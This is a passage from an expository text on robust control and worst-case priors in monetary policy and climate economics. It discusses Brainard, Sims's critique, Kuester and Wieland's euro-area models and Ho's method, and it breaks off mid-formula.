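Before economists adopted robust control, the usual view was that policymakers should act cautiously when they are unsure of a policy's effects. William Brainard gave the standard argument in 1967. Suppose a central bank wants to raise output by 1%, and each unit of stimulus raises it by either 0.5% or 1.5% with equal probability. One unit would raise output by 1% on average, but more stimulus also makes the result more variable. A central bank that minimises the expected squared error therefore uses only 0.8 units.

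A bank that minimises the worst squared error uses a full unit, which misses by 0.5% in either case. A Bayesian who puts 75% probability on the weaker effect would make the same choice. The variability gives her a reason to do less, but she also expects each unit to achieve less, which is a reason to do more, and the two cancel. So the case for caution can disappear when the probabilities are the worst ones for the bank.

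### Why robust rules were usually more aggressive

Onatski and Stock tried several limits on what the adversary could change. Under the loosest, it could replace the shocks with any disturbances of a given overall size. Under tighter limits, it could only introduce errors in the model itself, such as coefficients that change over time. The robust rule was more aggressive than the ordinary one in most of these cases, but it depended strongly on which limits they used.

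Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, studied an economy in which spending and prices depend on people's expectations and the central bank knows only a range for each parameter. His 2006 paper, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, added uncertainty about the shocks. He found that the robust rule would probably respond more strongly to both inflation and the output gap, so uncertainty about parameters does not by itself justify a cautious policy.

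Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, traced the aggression to persistent shocks in the worst case. They used a model by Laurence Ball in which shocks are unpredictable from one period to the next. Under the ordinary rule, slow swings in inflation and output contributed more to the bank's losses than quick ones did. The adversary therefore makes the shocks persistent, so that one bad shock tends to be followed by others. The bank protects itself by moving interest rates more strongly, which reduces the slow swings. With a penalty parameter ξ of 25, the detection error probability was 25% for 147 observations, and Hansen and Sargent thought it reasonable for a central bank to guard against errors of this size.

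Bidder and Dew-Becker's adversary also chose a slow-moving distortion. In monetary policy, however, Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, concluded that the aggressiveness of earlier robust rules probably came from overemphasising uncertainty about slow movements. They used data to estimate the uncertainty about a small US model's parameters, its lags and the persistence of its shocks.

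Persistent shocks can also call for a gentler response. Dennis (2005), in *Robust Control with Commitment*, studied a central bank that can make binding promises about future policy. The bank's worst case again has more persistent shocks, but if the baseline is right, the robust bank raises interest rates by less after an inflationary shock than a bank that fully trusts the baseline. It can rely on a promise to keep policy tight for longer, which restrains price rises immediately.

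A central bank that cannot commit to future policy lacks this option. *How Robustness Can Lower the Cost of Discretion* (Dennis 2007) models such a bank, which also fears persistent shocks, and finds that robustness increases its response to a supply shock by about a third. But the ability to make promises doesn't fully explain the difference. *Methods for Robust Control* (Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström 2006) uses a richer model with binding promises and finds that robustness makes policy more active. Knowing that the worst case contains persistent shocks is therefore not enough to tell whether policy should be more or less active.

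### A worst case with 50% unemployment

*Avoiding Nash Inflation* (Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, 2003) tested robust rules in an artificial economy, where the error in the central bank's model was known exactly. The economy comes from Sargent's account of US inflation in the 1970s. In it, unemployment falls below its normal level of 5% only when inflation is higher than people expected. The central bank does not understand this, and it estimates the relation between unemployment and inflation, giving more weight to recent data, and treats the result as a trade-off it can exploit.

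When the trade-off looks favourable, the bank raises inflation. The public anticipates the increase, so unemployment stays near 5% while inflation climbs towards 5%. Eventually a run of chance shocks makes the trade-off seem to vanish, and the bank brings inflation back to zero before the cycle starts again.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen first gave the bank a robust rule that assumed very little about how its model might be wrong. The adversary could add any error to unemployment, at a penalty proportional to the square of the error. The table shows the bank's average loss for several penalties, relative to the loss of a bank that ignores its doubts. The last column uses their formula to calculate the adversary's best move in a quarter when the bank's own model predicts 5% unemployment.

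| Penalty on squared errors | Average loss | Unemployment in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (no doubt) | 1.00 | 5% |
| 6 | 1.03 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 15% |
| 1.1 | 1.64 | 55% |
| 1.01 | 2.53 | 505% |

The more the bank tried to protect itself, the worse it did. For example, suppose unemployment starts at 5% and the bank estimates that each point of inflation lowers it by only 0.1 points. The ordinary rule sets inflation at 0.5%. With a penalty of 1.1, the robust rule sets inflation at about 5%, which would be the best choice if unemployment were otherwise heading for 50%.

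An official who saw that figure would surely have rejected the rule, and at a penalty of 1.01 the worst case is impossible. A likelihood test would also have exposed the problem. Even with a penalty of 6, the adversary adds one percentage point to unemployment every quarter, about three times the standard deviation of the model's unemployment shocks, and the test would detect this within a year.

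The worst case was also the wrong kind of error. The bank mistakenly believed that inflation creates jobs, and an adversary that simply adds to unemployment gives a bank that believes this a reason to create more inflation.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen then let the adversary change only the two estimated coefficients, within a band around their past averages. While inflation is positive, the worst slope in the band is the one at which inflation reduces unemployment least, and that slope is much closer to the truth. The average loss fell to 0.90 with a band of two standard errors on each side, and to 0.79 with a quarter of a standard error. A bank that could commit to zero inflation would achieve a loss of 0.77. The wider bands kept inflation at zero on average but made it volatile, and a band of only 0.2 standard errors was too narrow to stop inflation from rising.

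Brainard's kind of caution did not help. A bank that allowed for sampling error in its estimates had a loss of 1.07. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen concluded that a policymaker needs some idea of where the model's errors come from. This is sensible, but it weakens one of the main attractions of robust control, its apparent protection against errors nobody has identified.

Cogley, Colacito, Hansen and Sargent studied a better-informed central bank in *Robustness and U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (2008). The bank gives some weight to a model in which it can exploit a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and some to a model in which it cannot. If it trusts both models and the weights, it has a reason to experiment, because the economy's response will help show which model is right. Cogley et al. then let the bank doubt the models, the weights, or both, and found that doubts about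 the models change its policy differently from doubts about the weights.

### Sims's critique

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Christopher Sims responded to early versions of the work by Giannoni, by Onatski and Stock, and by Hansen and Sargent. He argued that they had applied worst-case analysis to the wrong parts of their models.

*Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies* (Giordani and Söderlind, 2004) recounts the experiment that motivates much of this field. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must bet on. They act as though red and blue each had a probability below 50% in the second urn, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. A minimax rule with a set of priors explains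 this behaviour well, but explaining behaviour is different from recommending it.

Sims did not think this gave a central bank a reason to behave the same way. Minimax choices can violate the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer one option whether or not some event occurs, you should prefer it before you know whether the event will occur. A person who applies minimax afresh to each decision can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Sims expected most policymakers to change their behaviour if they saw these consequences.

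This objection is stronger against a fixed set of priors than against a penalised adversary. In a simple one-off decision, the penalty works like extra risk aversion, which does not violate the sure-thing principle. But the rest of Sims's argument does not depend on this point.

Sims accepted that minimax can be a useful shortcut for constructing a prior. Most people cannot write down their beliefs about every parameter of an economic model and every connection between them, so they use conventional priors or follow procedures whose implied beliefs they would reject if they saw them. A minimax calculation may produce a prior that seems reasonable on reflection but leads to a very different decision. Like Good, Sims thought that the policymaker should compare this prior with beliefs assessed more directly, and discard it if it makes no sense. The worst case with 55% unemployment would fail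 this check.

Sims thought macroeconomists were more likely to make the opposite mistake, letting the adversary vary only a narrow range of features that were technically convenient and uncontroversial. The worst case would then look sensible, the robust rule would stay close to the original one, and people might be "misled by the rhetoric of robustness" into neglecting the larger uncertainties.

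He named two questions that he considered much more important than the exact coefficients. One was whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, and he saw weak evidence in both directions. The other was whether prices could spiral out of the central bank's control. He worried less about inflation than deflation, and doubted that a bank would lose control at any inflation rate below about 15%. But if a bank aimed for very low inflation, a surprise could push interest rates close to zero, where the bank could not cut them further. Prices would then depend largely on the government's budget decisions.

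None of the three papers allowed for these possibilities. All used linear approximations that ignore the lower limit on interest rates and the role of fiscal policy. Onatski and Stock ruled out any long-run trade-off between inflation and output. Giannoni's paper and Hansen and Sargent's paper both used a model with such a trade-off, but assumed that output above its normal level is as bad as output below it.

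Sims also gave a mathematical reason why these exercises would miss the main effects of uncertainty. Suppose Brainard's bank normally needs to raise output by 10%, but this quarter needs to raise it by 11%. Without uncertainty, it would use 10 units of stimulus in normal times and one more this quarter. With uncertainty, it uses only 0.8 units for each 1%, so the normal amount falls from 10 to 8 and the extra amount from 1 to 0.8. The papers measured everything as a deviation from normal, so they could pick up the reduction of 0.2 in the extra amount but not the reduction of 2 in the normal amount.

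### The replies, and the omissions after 2008 and 2021

Some replies questioned whether a central bank could do what Sims wanted. Onatski and Stock argued that a realistic model has too many parameters for anyone to elicit a policymaker's beliefs about all of them. They also argued that a policymaker may fear a breakdown without being able to identify its source. Giordani and Söderlind added that nobody could list every possible model of an economy, let alone assign each a probability. Sims was not persuaded that minimax was easier in practice, because Rudebusch had already used explicit probabilities to analyse several kinds of uncertainty in models of similar size.

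In their later work, Hansen and Sargent accept much of what Sims said and advise inspecting the worst-case prior. They still disagree with him about the final step, because their policymaker may never arrive at a single prior she trusts.

This does not fully answer the complaint about omissions. In principle, a penalised adversary can imitate a missing feature, such as the lower limit on interest rates, by adding bad shocks to output whenever the rule calls for a negative rate. But Giordani and Söderlind point out that in a linear model with a quadratic loss, the adversary always chooses distortions that are linear in the state of the economy. Such a worst case treats booms and slumps symmetrically, so it will not reveal a danger that exists only in slumps.

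Data may not reveal that a policymaker's model is wrong. In their 2001 paper, Hansen and Sargent discuss a government whose model fits everything that has happened so far but is wrong about what would happen in other circumstances. Even an infinite record of the same kind would not expose the error, so critics have to argue from theory or wait for an unprecedented event.

The United States had such an event in December 2008, when the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero and kept it there for seven years. Suppose that inflation is 1%, output is 7% below its sustainable level, and the bank's targets imply a normal interest rate of 4% with inflation at 2%. Taylor's coefficients then give a rate of −1%, and a more aggressive rule, with coefficients of 2 and 1, gives −5%. An aggressive bank might have avoided such a deep slump by cutting rates earlier, but a model without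 a lower limit on rates can't be used to check whether that would be enough. The permanent deflation that Sims feared did not arrive, and the Federal Reserve found other tools, such as buying bonds. Still, he had identified a danger that was missing from the robust rules of the time, seven years before it dominated US policy.

The evidence from the inflation that began in 2021 is more mixed. In June 2021, Federal Reserve policymakers' median forecasts were for inflation of 3.4% in 2021 and 2.1% in 2022. Inflation in 2022 was nearly 6% on the same measure. This looks very much like the persistent inflationary shock in the worst cases that robust rules guarded against, so those worst cases were not as harmless as Sims suggested.

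But Congress had also approved roughly $5 trillion of pandemic relief, and economists still disagree about how much of the inflation came from this spending and how much from disrupted supply. A model without a government budget cannot help settle that question. Sims's judgement that a central bank would keep control at moderate rates of inflation held up well. Consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022 and had fallen to 3% a year later, after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by five percentage points. Neither episode settled whether steady inflation helps or harms output in the long run.

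### An error that the detection test missed

Even when a worst case looks plausible and passes the detection test, the calculations around it can be seriously wrong. To find out how much worse a robust rule performs if the baseline is right, economists run the rule in the baseline model. In 2003, Hansen and Sargent published a method for doing this when policymakers make binding promises. It solves for the worst case and then sets the adversary's distortions to zero. Dennis showed that this generally gives the wrong answer.

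The solution contains extra variables, called *shadow prices*, that record the central bank's commitments. A robust bank makes these commitments with the worst case in mind and keeps them even if the worst case never happens. Removing the distortions should therefore change how the shocks evolve without changing how the commitments evolve, but the 2003 method changed both.

Dennis began with a simple New Keynesian model, in which firms change their prices only occasionally and people look ahead. He set the penalty to give a detection error probability of 10% for 200 observations. In the baseline, 80% of a shock to firms' markups remains after one quarter. In the worst case, nearly 89% remains, so the shock takes almost six quarters to halve instead of three. A central bank could reasonably fear this, because a lasting markup shock forces it to choose between higher inflation and lower output.

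Dennis then traced the effects of a 1% markup shock in the baseline model. With the 2003 method, the robust bank raised interest rates more than a bank that fully trusted its model, yet inflation stayed above normal until the shock had faded. This was suspicious because a bank that can make binding promises usually plans to push inflation slightly below normal later, which discourages firms from raising prices now. When Dennis treated the promises correctly, the robust bank raised rates less than the trusting bank. The mistake had reversed the conclusion about whether robustness makes policy more aggressive. Giordani and Söderlind had also used the 2003 method in their analysis of binding promises.

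The results were stranger in a model where wages as well as prices adjust slowly. With a penalty of 500, the 2003 method produced a spike in interest rates. At 380, they oscillated, and at 356, the oscillations grew without limit. The detection error probability was above 49% in all three cases, which would normally suggest that the adversary was having almost no effect.

The test compares how the shocks behave under the two models, so it missed the mistake, which affected only how the bank and the public respond to the shocks. Plotting the path of interest rates exposed the mistake immediately, and comparing losses would have exposed it too. In the unstable case, the bank's loss was higher with no distortions than with the supposedly worst ones, which cannot happen if the calculation is right.

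Dennis sent his paper to Hansen and Sargent in 2005. They acknowledged the error and reformulated the problem in the manuscript of their book *Robustness*. In the new version, the central bank also fears that errors in the model will distort the public's expectations. Dennis proved that the adversary's distortions then do not affect how the promises evolve, so setting them to zero is safe.

In the revision, the simple model's worst case still makes markup shocks much more persistent, with a detection error probability of 10%. But the robust policy is now identical to the policy of a bank with no doubts, whatever the penalty, because the bank can use its influence over expectations to insulate the economy completely from the errors it fears. In the model with slow-moving wages, robustness still matters, mainly through the bank's promises about future policy.

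The detection error probability is also a poor guide to how much a robust rule raises the central bank's loss when the baseline model is correct. Dennis and colleagues set the probability at 20% under two assumptions about timing. The robust rule raised the loss by 49% when the central bank acted after seeing the current shocks, but by only 2.1% when it acted before seeing them. The two worst cases were equally hard to detect, but one changed only the average size of future shocks, while the other also changed their volatility.

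Publishing only the worst-case shocks may also mislead readers. For the central bank that cannot make binding promises, Dennis reported the shock equations and also charted the probability distributions of inflation, consumption and interest rates. In the equations, the persistence of a supply shock rises only from 0.50 to about 0.55, but the charts show that this makes extreme inflation considerably more likely. They also show that the bank expects lower consumption next quarter, because it expects to raise interest rates to fight the inflation it fears.

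In this model, the robust rule improves the bank's average performance even if its fears are groundless. A bank that cannot commit to future policy tends to do too little to stabilise inflation, and exaggerated fears of inflation partly correct this. Good results from such a rule therefore would not be evidence that the worst case was true.

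## The euro area: the weights a cautious rule puts on rival models

When eleven countries adopted the euro in January 1999, the European Central Bank (ECB) had to set interest rates for an economy with no history under a single currency. ECB economists constructed euro-area data for earlier years by combining national figures, then used these data to estimate several models, which differed in how they described the economy. Kuester and Wieland (2008), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, looked for an interest-rate rule that would do tolerably well in four of these models. Their adversary can choose only among the four, so the worst-case prior consists of one weight for each model, which an official can judge without knowing any statistics.

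### Four models and six rules

In the Area-Wide Model, which the ECB used in its forecasting, people form expectations mainly from past experience. Inflation therefore changes slowly, reaching its lowest point more than five years after a surprise rise in interest rates. In the Smets–Wouters model, households and firms plan ahead, and the effects of a rate rise fade fastest. Two models by Coenen and Wieland lie between these extremes and differ in how they treat wage contracts. In the Taylor-contract model, inflation soon returns to normal after a shock. In the Fuhrer–Moore model, workers compare their real wages with those in other contracts, which gives past inflation more influence and makes inflation harder to stabilise.

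Kuester and Wieland considered rules of the form

interest rate = ρ × last quarter's rate + α × inflation + β × output gap.

The bank's loss is the variance of inflation, plus half the variance of quarterly changes in the interest rate, plus a chosen weight times the variance of the output gap. The table gives the losses when this weight is zero, which is close to the ECB's legal mandate to put price stability first. The figures come from Kuester and Wieland (2005), an earlier version of the paper with the same title. The equal-weights rule minimises the average loss across the four models, and the minimax rule minimises the largest loss.

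| Rule | ρ, α, β | Fuhrer–Moore | Taylor-contract | Smets–Wouters | Area-Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for Fuhrer–Moore | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Best for Taylor-contract | 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | unstable |
| Best for Smets–Wouters | 1.0, 0.4, 0.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | unstable |
| Best for Area-Wide | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Equal weights | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
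| Minimax | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Relying on a single model is dangerous. The best rule for the Smets–Wouters model changes interest rates very gradually, which works if people anticipate the later changes. In the Area-Wide Model, people mostly don't anticipate them, so inflation spirals out of control under the same rule.

The equal-weights rule avoids these disasters. Compared with it, the minimax rule lowers the largest loss by 7% and raises the average loss by 17%. If the bank cares as much about output as about inflation, the largest loss again falls by 7%, but the average rises by only 6%. Kuester and Wieland considered this a moderate sacrifice for insurance, and then asked what a policymaker would have to believe to choose the minimax rule.

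### Recovering the weights

One can restate the minimax problem as choosing a rule and a ceiling, and making the ceiling as low as possible while keeping the loss in every model at or below it. The solution comes with a number for each model, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, which measures how much lower the ceiling could go if that model were allowed to exceed it slightly. The multipliers are never negative, they add up to one, and they are zero for any model whose loss is below the ceiling. At the minimax rule, they also satisfy

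sum over models of (multiplier × change in that model's loss) = 0

for any very small change in ρ, α or β. A Bayesian who used the multipliers as probabilities would find the same condition at her best rule, so Kuester and Wieland read them as the implied prior. The condition covers only small changes, so in principle a very different rule might suit this Bayesian better.

The Fuhrer–Moore model gets 100% of the weight if the bank ignores output, 98.9% if output counts half as much as inflation, and 96.1% if they count equally. The Area-Wide Model gets the rest, and the other two models get nothing.

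As the table shows, even the best rule for the Fuhrer–Moore model leaves a loss of 2.9 in that model, and the same rule gives a smaller loss in every other model. The bank cannot reduce its worst-case loss any further, so it adopts the best rule for this model, the hardest to stabilise. When output counts equally, the best Fuhrer–Moore rule gives a loss of 5.2 in that model and 5.8 in the Area-Wide Model. The bank then adjusts the rule until both losses are about 5.2, which results in a weight of 3.9% on the Area-Wide Model.

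With weights of 96.1% on the Fuhrer–Moore model and 3.9% on the Area-Wide Model, a small change in the rule that added 0.01 to the Fuhrer–Moore loss would also cut the Area-Wide loss by about 0.25. The bank refuses that trade, but anyone who gave the Fuhrer–Moore model a 90% chance of being right and the Area-Wide Model 10% would accept it.

Kuester and Wieland concluded that Sims's complaint about unreasonable priors applied to their minimax rule. They had tried to prevent this by including only models that ECB staff had developed and that matched some features of European data. But, as with Chamberlain's screened priors, the adversary put almost all its weight on one candidate, the Fuhrer–Moore model, and nobody at the ECB in 1999 had grounds to be nearly certain of that model.

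As in the flood example, a policymaker choosing between only two options needs a less extreme belief to justify minimax. Given the losses above, she would prefer minimax to equal weights once she gave the Fuhrer–Moore model a probability of about two-thirds and divided the rest equally among the other models.

A bigger problem is that most of the Fuhrer–Moore loss is unavoidable. If that model is right, the bank loses at least 2.9 under any rule of this form, so the model's high loss is a poor reason to let it determine policy. Compared with equal weights, the minimax rule reduces the loss in the Fuhrer–Moore model by only 0.2 and adds 1.1 to the loss in the Area-Wide Model.

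Like other worst-case priors, the weights depend on how the bank measures its losses. In their 2005 version, Kuester and Wieland replaced the squares in the loss function with other powers, for a bank that cares equally about inflation and output. The weight on the Fuhrer–Moore model was 100% with the first power, 87% with the fifth and 78% with the tenth. Higher powers penalise large deviations more heavily, and the output swings in the Area-Wide Model are larger than the inflation swings in the Fuhrer–Moore model.

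### Small errors in carrying out the rule

Central banks never follow a rule exactly, so Kuester and Wieland changed one coefficient at a time and recalculated the losses. They call a rule *fault tolerant* if small changes do little harm in any of the models. The equal-weights rule was fault tolerant, although less so for changes in ρ than for changes in the other two coefficients.

The minimax rule failed because it was close to the region where the Area-Wide economy becomes unstable, so raising ρ slightly above its chosen value steeply increased the Area-Wide loss. The implied weights partly reveal this sensitivity. When output and inflation count equally, the Area-Wide loss changes about 25 times as fast as the Fuhrer–Moore loss near the minimax rule, so a central bank that deviates slightly in the wrong direction sharply increases the Area-Wide loss.

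A rule can therefore be robust to the choice of model but fragile in daily use. To see this, an official would need to know both the weights and how quickly each loss changes.

### A compromise between averaging and minimax

Kuester and Wieland did not give up on insurance. They proposed that the bank minimise

(1 − e) × average loss under its own prior + e × largest loss,

where e is between 0 and 1 and measures how much insurance the bank wants. With e = 0 the bank is an ordinary Bayesian, and with e = 1 it follows the minimax rule.

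They set e to 0.5 and tried three priors: equal weights, almost all the weight on the Area-Wide Model, and almost all the weight on the Smets–Wouters model. To make the results easier to interpret, they converted each rule's extra loss in a model, relative to the best rule for that model, into an equivalent increase in the standard deviation of inflation, which they call the *implied inflation premium*. The table gives this premium in percentage points, again for a bank that puts no weight on output. FM, TC, SW and AW stand for the Fuhrer–Moore, Taylor-contract, Smets–Wouters and Area-Wide models.

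| Rule | Implied weights, % (FM / TC / SW / AW) | Premium in FM | Premium in TC | Premium in SW | Premium in AW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Minimax | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Compromise, equal prior | 62.5 / 12.5 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Compromise, AW prior | 50 / 0 / 0 / 50 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
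| Compromise, SW prior | 50 / 0 / 50 / 0 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The compromise with an equal prior looks worthwhile. Converting its premiums back into losses suggests that it raises the average loss by about 5%, compared with 17% for minimax, and achieves roughly 70% of minimax's reduction in the largest loss. It is also much more fault tolerant than the minimax rule.

The last row is less encouraging, because a bank that trusts the Smets–Wouters model and insures itself this way does worse in the Area-Wide Model than a bank that follows minimax. The bank's prior gives the Area-Wide Model almost no weight, and that model does not produce the largest loss, so nothing in the calculation protects the bank against it. This rule also fails the fault tolerance test.

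The implied weights are easier to accept under the compromise, but partly by construction. With an equal prior, the 62.5% on the Fuhrer–Moore model is half of 25% plus half of 100%. This weight reflects how much insurance the bank chose by setting e = 0.5, a choice it still has to justify. Kuester and Wieland recommend repeating the calculation, with policymakers revising both their prior and their choice of e after seeing the weights and premiums.

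### Checking the implied prior against data

Kuester and Wieland gave the four models equal probabilities in early 1999 and updated those probabilities every quarter with new euro-area data on output, inflation and interest rates. By the end of 2005, the Taylor-contract model, which had zero weight in the minimax prior, had a probability of about 70%, and the other three had about 10% each.

The *marginal likelihood* measures how well a prior fits the data. It is the average of the models' likelihoods, weighted by the prior. Because Kuester and Wieland started from equal probabilities, their final probabilities imply likelihoods in the ratio 7 to 1 to 1 to 1. On that scale, the marginal likelihood is 2.5 for the equal prior, 1.75 for the compromise based on it, and 1 for the minimax prior, which puts all its weight on the Fuhrer–Moore model. The minimax prior therefore fits 40% as well as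 the equal prior, which counts against it but is far from decisive. These figures are rough because they depend on how one removes trends from the data and on the assumption that each model's parameters stay fixed.

A simpler comparison gives stronger evidence against the Fuhrer–Moore model. If the ECB follows a rule estimated from past interest rates, the model implies that inflation has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. In the data it was about 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.1. This high volatility is why the model dominates the minimax calculation, and it is also the model's clearest conflict with the data.

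A bank that follows minimax cannot use any of this evidence, because its rule stays the same as long as all four models stay on the list, however improbable the worst one becomes. The equal-weights and compromise rules can change, but their coefficients moved only slightly between 1999 and 2005. One likely reason is that every rule in the first table performs well in the Taylor-contract model, with a loss between 1.0 and 1.3, so becoming more confident in that model gives the bank little reason to change its rule.

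### Varying only what the data cannot revise

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, make the more general objection that an economist who searches for the worst prior after seeing the data may base her decision on a prior that fits the data very poorly. An ordinary minimax calculation does not prevent this, and she may then mistake a conflict between the prior and the data for genuine uncertainty.

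Their remedy is to divide the prior into a part that data can revise and a part that they cannot, and let the adversary change only the second part. One of their examples is a labour market in which an economist observes how wages and employment grow. She wants to know the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage by which people increase their work when wages rise by 1%. Shocks to supply and demand both move wages and employment, so even unlimited data will only give her a range. If the covariance of wage and employment growth is positive, the elasticity lies between

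covariance ÷ variance of wage growth and variance of employment growth ÷ covariance.

If the variances are 1 for wages and 2 for employment, and the covariance is 0.5, the elasticity is between 0.5 and 4. More data would make the estimates of these limits more precise but would not show where between them the true value lies.

The economist therefore keeps a single prior for the variances and covariance. For the elasticity, she starts from a benchmark prior within the range, perhaps based on earlier studies, and lets the adversary distort it up to a limit on relative entropy. Every prior the adversary can choose has the same marginal likelihood, so the worst case cannot fit the data worse than the benchmark. Giacomini and colleagues suggest setting the limit so that the prior means it allows match a range already known from other research, which is more concrete than choosing an amount of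 entropy directly.

This solves the problem of poor fit, but economists can then no longer use fit to judge the worst case. If the adversary moves most of the probability to elasticities near 4, the economist can object only on grounds outside the data, such as what she knows about how people respond to wages.

The remedy also doesn't transfer directly to the euro area. Kuester and Wieland's models have fixed parameters and make different predictions, so data can revise all four weights, and the remedy would leave the adversary nothing to change. For cases like this, Giacomini and colleagues mention admitting only priors whose marginal likelihood exceeds some threshold, but they leave the details for later work. With the probabilities from 2005, requiring a prior to fit at least as well as equal weights would force the adversary to leave 25% of the weight on the Taylor-contract model. That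 would rule out the most extreme prior, but the adversary could still be quite pessimistic, putting the other 75% on the Fuhrer–Moore model.

### Worst-case priors in large models

With four models, a reader can inspect the implied prior directly. This is harder with a modern macroeconomic model, which may have dozens of uncertain parameters and a prior that may be unreasonable only for certain combinations of them. *Global Robust Bayesian Analysis in Large Models* (Ho, 2020) develops a way to find the combinations that matter.

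Ho starts with an estimated quantity, such as the effect of an interest-rate cut on output, and asks how little one could change the prior to move the estimate to some target value. The closest such prior in relative entropy is

worst-case prior ∝ original prior × exp[k × likelihood × (quantity − target)],

where k is a constant that makes the estimate equal the target. This resembles the exponential formula for the flood example, except that the likelihood now appears in the exponent. Changing the prior has little effect on the estimate in places where the likelihood is close to zero, so the adversary concentrates on values that the data support. However many parameters the model has, the economist needs to solve for only one number, k. She can then reweight simulated draws from her original prior and posterior, moving in small steps if the weights become too extreme.

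Ho constructed two estimation problems with the same prior and almost identical posteriors, both with a mean of 0.94. With the same limit on relative entropy, the adversary could lower the mean to 0.22 in the first problem and to zero in the second, where the likelihood had another peak at −1 that the original prior had hidden.

An economist still has to decide whether a given relative entropy is large. Ho warns that detection error probabilities are misleading for this purpose. As the data become more informative, the adversary needs to change the prior only in a smaller region, so relative entropy falls and the estimate can appear more sensitive to the prior when it is actually less so. Ho therefore rescales relative entropy, R, into a number r. With one parameter,

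R = r × (prior density at the posterior mean ÷ prior density at the prior mean) × (spread of the likelihood ÷ spread of the prior),

where spread means standard deviation. With several parameters, the last ratio compares volumes, and Ho multiplies by a further 1.6 for each parameter.

His rule of thumb is that r below 0.05 is small and r above 0.50 is large. In a simple model with normal distributions, an r of 0.05 moves the estimate by about a quarter of a posterior standard deviation, and an r of 0.50 moves it by about one. Suppose the prior and posterior have the same mean. If the likelihood is a tenth as wide as the prior, a relative entropy of 0.05 gives r = 0.5, which is large. If the likelihood is as wide as the prior, the same relative entropy gives r = 0.05, which is at the edge of small.

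Ho applied the method to a 36-parameter model of the US economy that Smets and Wouters published in 2007. He examined the estimated rise in output after a one-point cut in interest rates, along with its 68% error bands. Changing the prior on four parameters for wage and price adjustment, with r at only 0.00025, raised the upper band by as much as one posterior standard deviation. In the simple normal model, the same r would have moved it by about 0.01. The lower band hardly moved, so a policymaker using this model should worry more about underestimating the effect of a rate cut than about overestimating it.

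Giacomini and colleagues objected to an earlier version of Ho's method because it lets the adversary choose priors that conflict with the data. In the 2020 version, an economist can restrict the ratio of the worst-case prior's marginal likelihood to the original prior's, the same ratio that was 40% for the minimax prior in the euro area. But a worst case can also come from parameter values that the data support. When Ho changed the prior for the central bank's behaviour to reduce the lower band, the posterior for the bank's response to inflation developed a second peak near 2.75. The data supported values near this peak, but the original prior had favoured smaller ones.

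Publishing only the average of each parameter under the worst-case prior would have hidden most of this. In the worst case for the upper band one year after the rate cut, the prior mean of wage rigidity rose by less than 0.01 prior standard deviations, while its posterior mean rose by about 0.5 posterior standard deviations. The posterior mean moved because the prior's shape had changed in the region that the data supported. An inspector therefore needs to see the whole prior and the posterior it produces.

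## Climate sensitivity: conflicting estimates and catastrophic tails

*Climate sensitivity* is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm, on average, if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2–4.5°C. It narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C in 2021. Economists need more than a range to value emissions cuts, because a small chance of extreme warming can matter more than the central estimate. They can choose from many published probability distributions, but these conflict, especially about extreme warming.

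### Why the estimates disagree

Scientists usually estimate climate sensitivity by running climate models in many configurations and weighting the runs. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, list several reasons why the results differ. Some studies treat every configuration as equally likely, some use a prior elicited from experts, and most of the recent ones give more weight to configurations that reproduce past observations. Those observations may be twentieth-century temperatures, the cooling after volcanic eruptions, or evidence about ancient climates. The climate models also represent physical processes differently.

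Much of the disagreement is about high values, partly because of how feedbacks work. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2°C. Changes in clouds, ice and water vapour amplify this warming, so that

climate sensitivity = 1.2 ÷ (1 − g),

where g measures the strength of the feedbacks. If g is 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3°C. Lowering g by 0.2 reduces it to 2°C, but raising g by 0.2 increases it to 6°C. A modest, symmetrical uncertainty about g therefore produces a long upper tail.

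Pooling the estimates objectively is very difficult. The studies share data and modelling assumptions, so they are not independent, and nobody knows how to measure the overlap. Most of them have already used the historical record, so it can't be used to test them independently, and Heal and Millner point out that a decisive test would need a second Earth.

### Twenty distributions and an ambiguity-averse planner

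Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, gave each of 20 published distributions for climate sensitivity a weight of 5%, because they saw no objective way to rank them. Four studies contributed two distributions each, based on different priors, so equal weighting counts those studies twice as much as the others.

Their planner uses the *smooth ambiguity model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005. For each distribution m, she calculates the expected utility of a policy, EU(m). She then ranks policies by

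sum over distributions of p(m) × φ(EU(m)),

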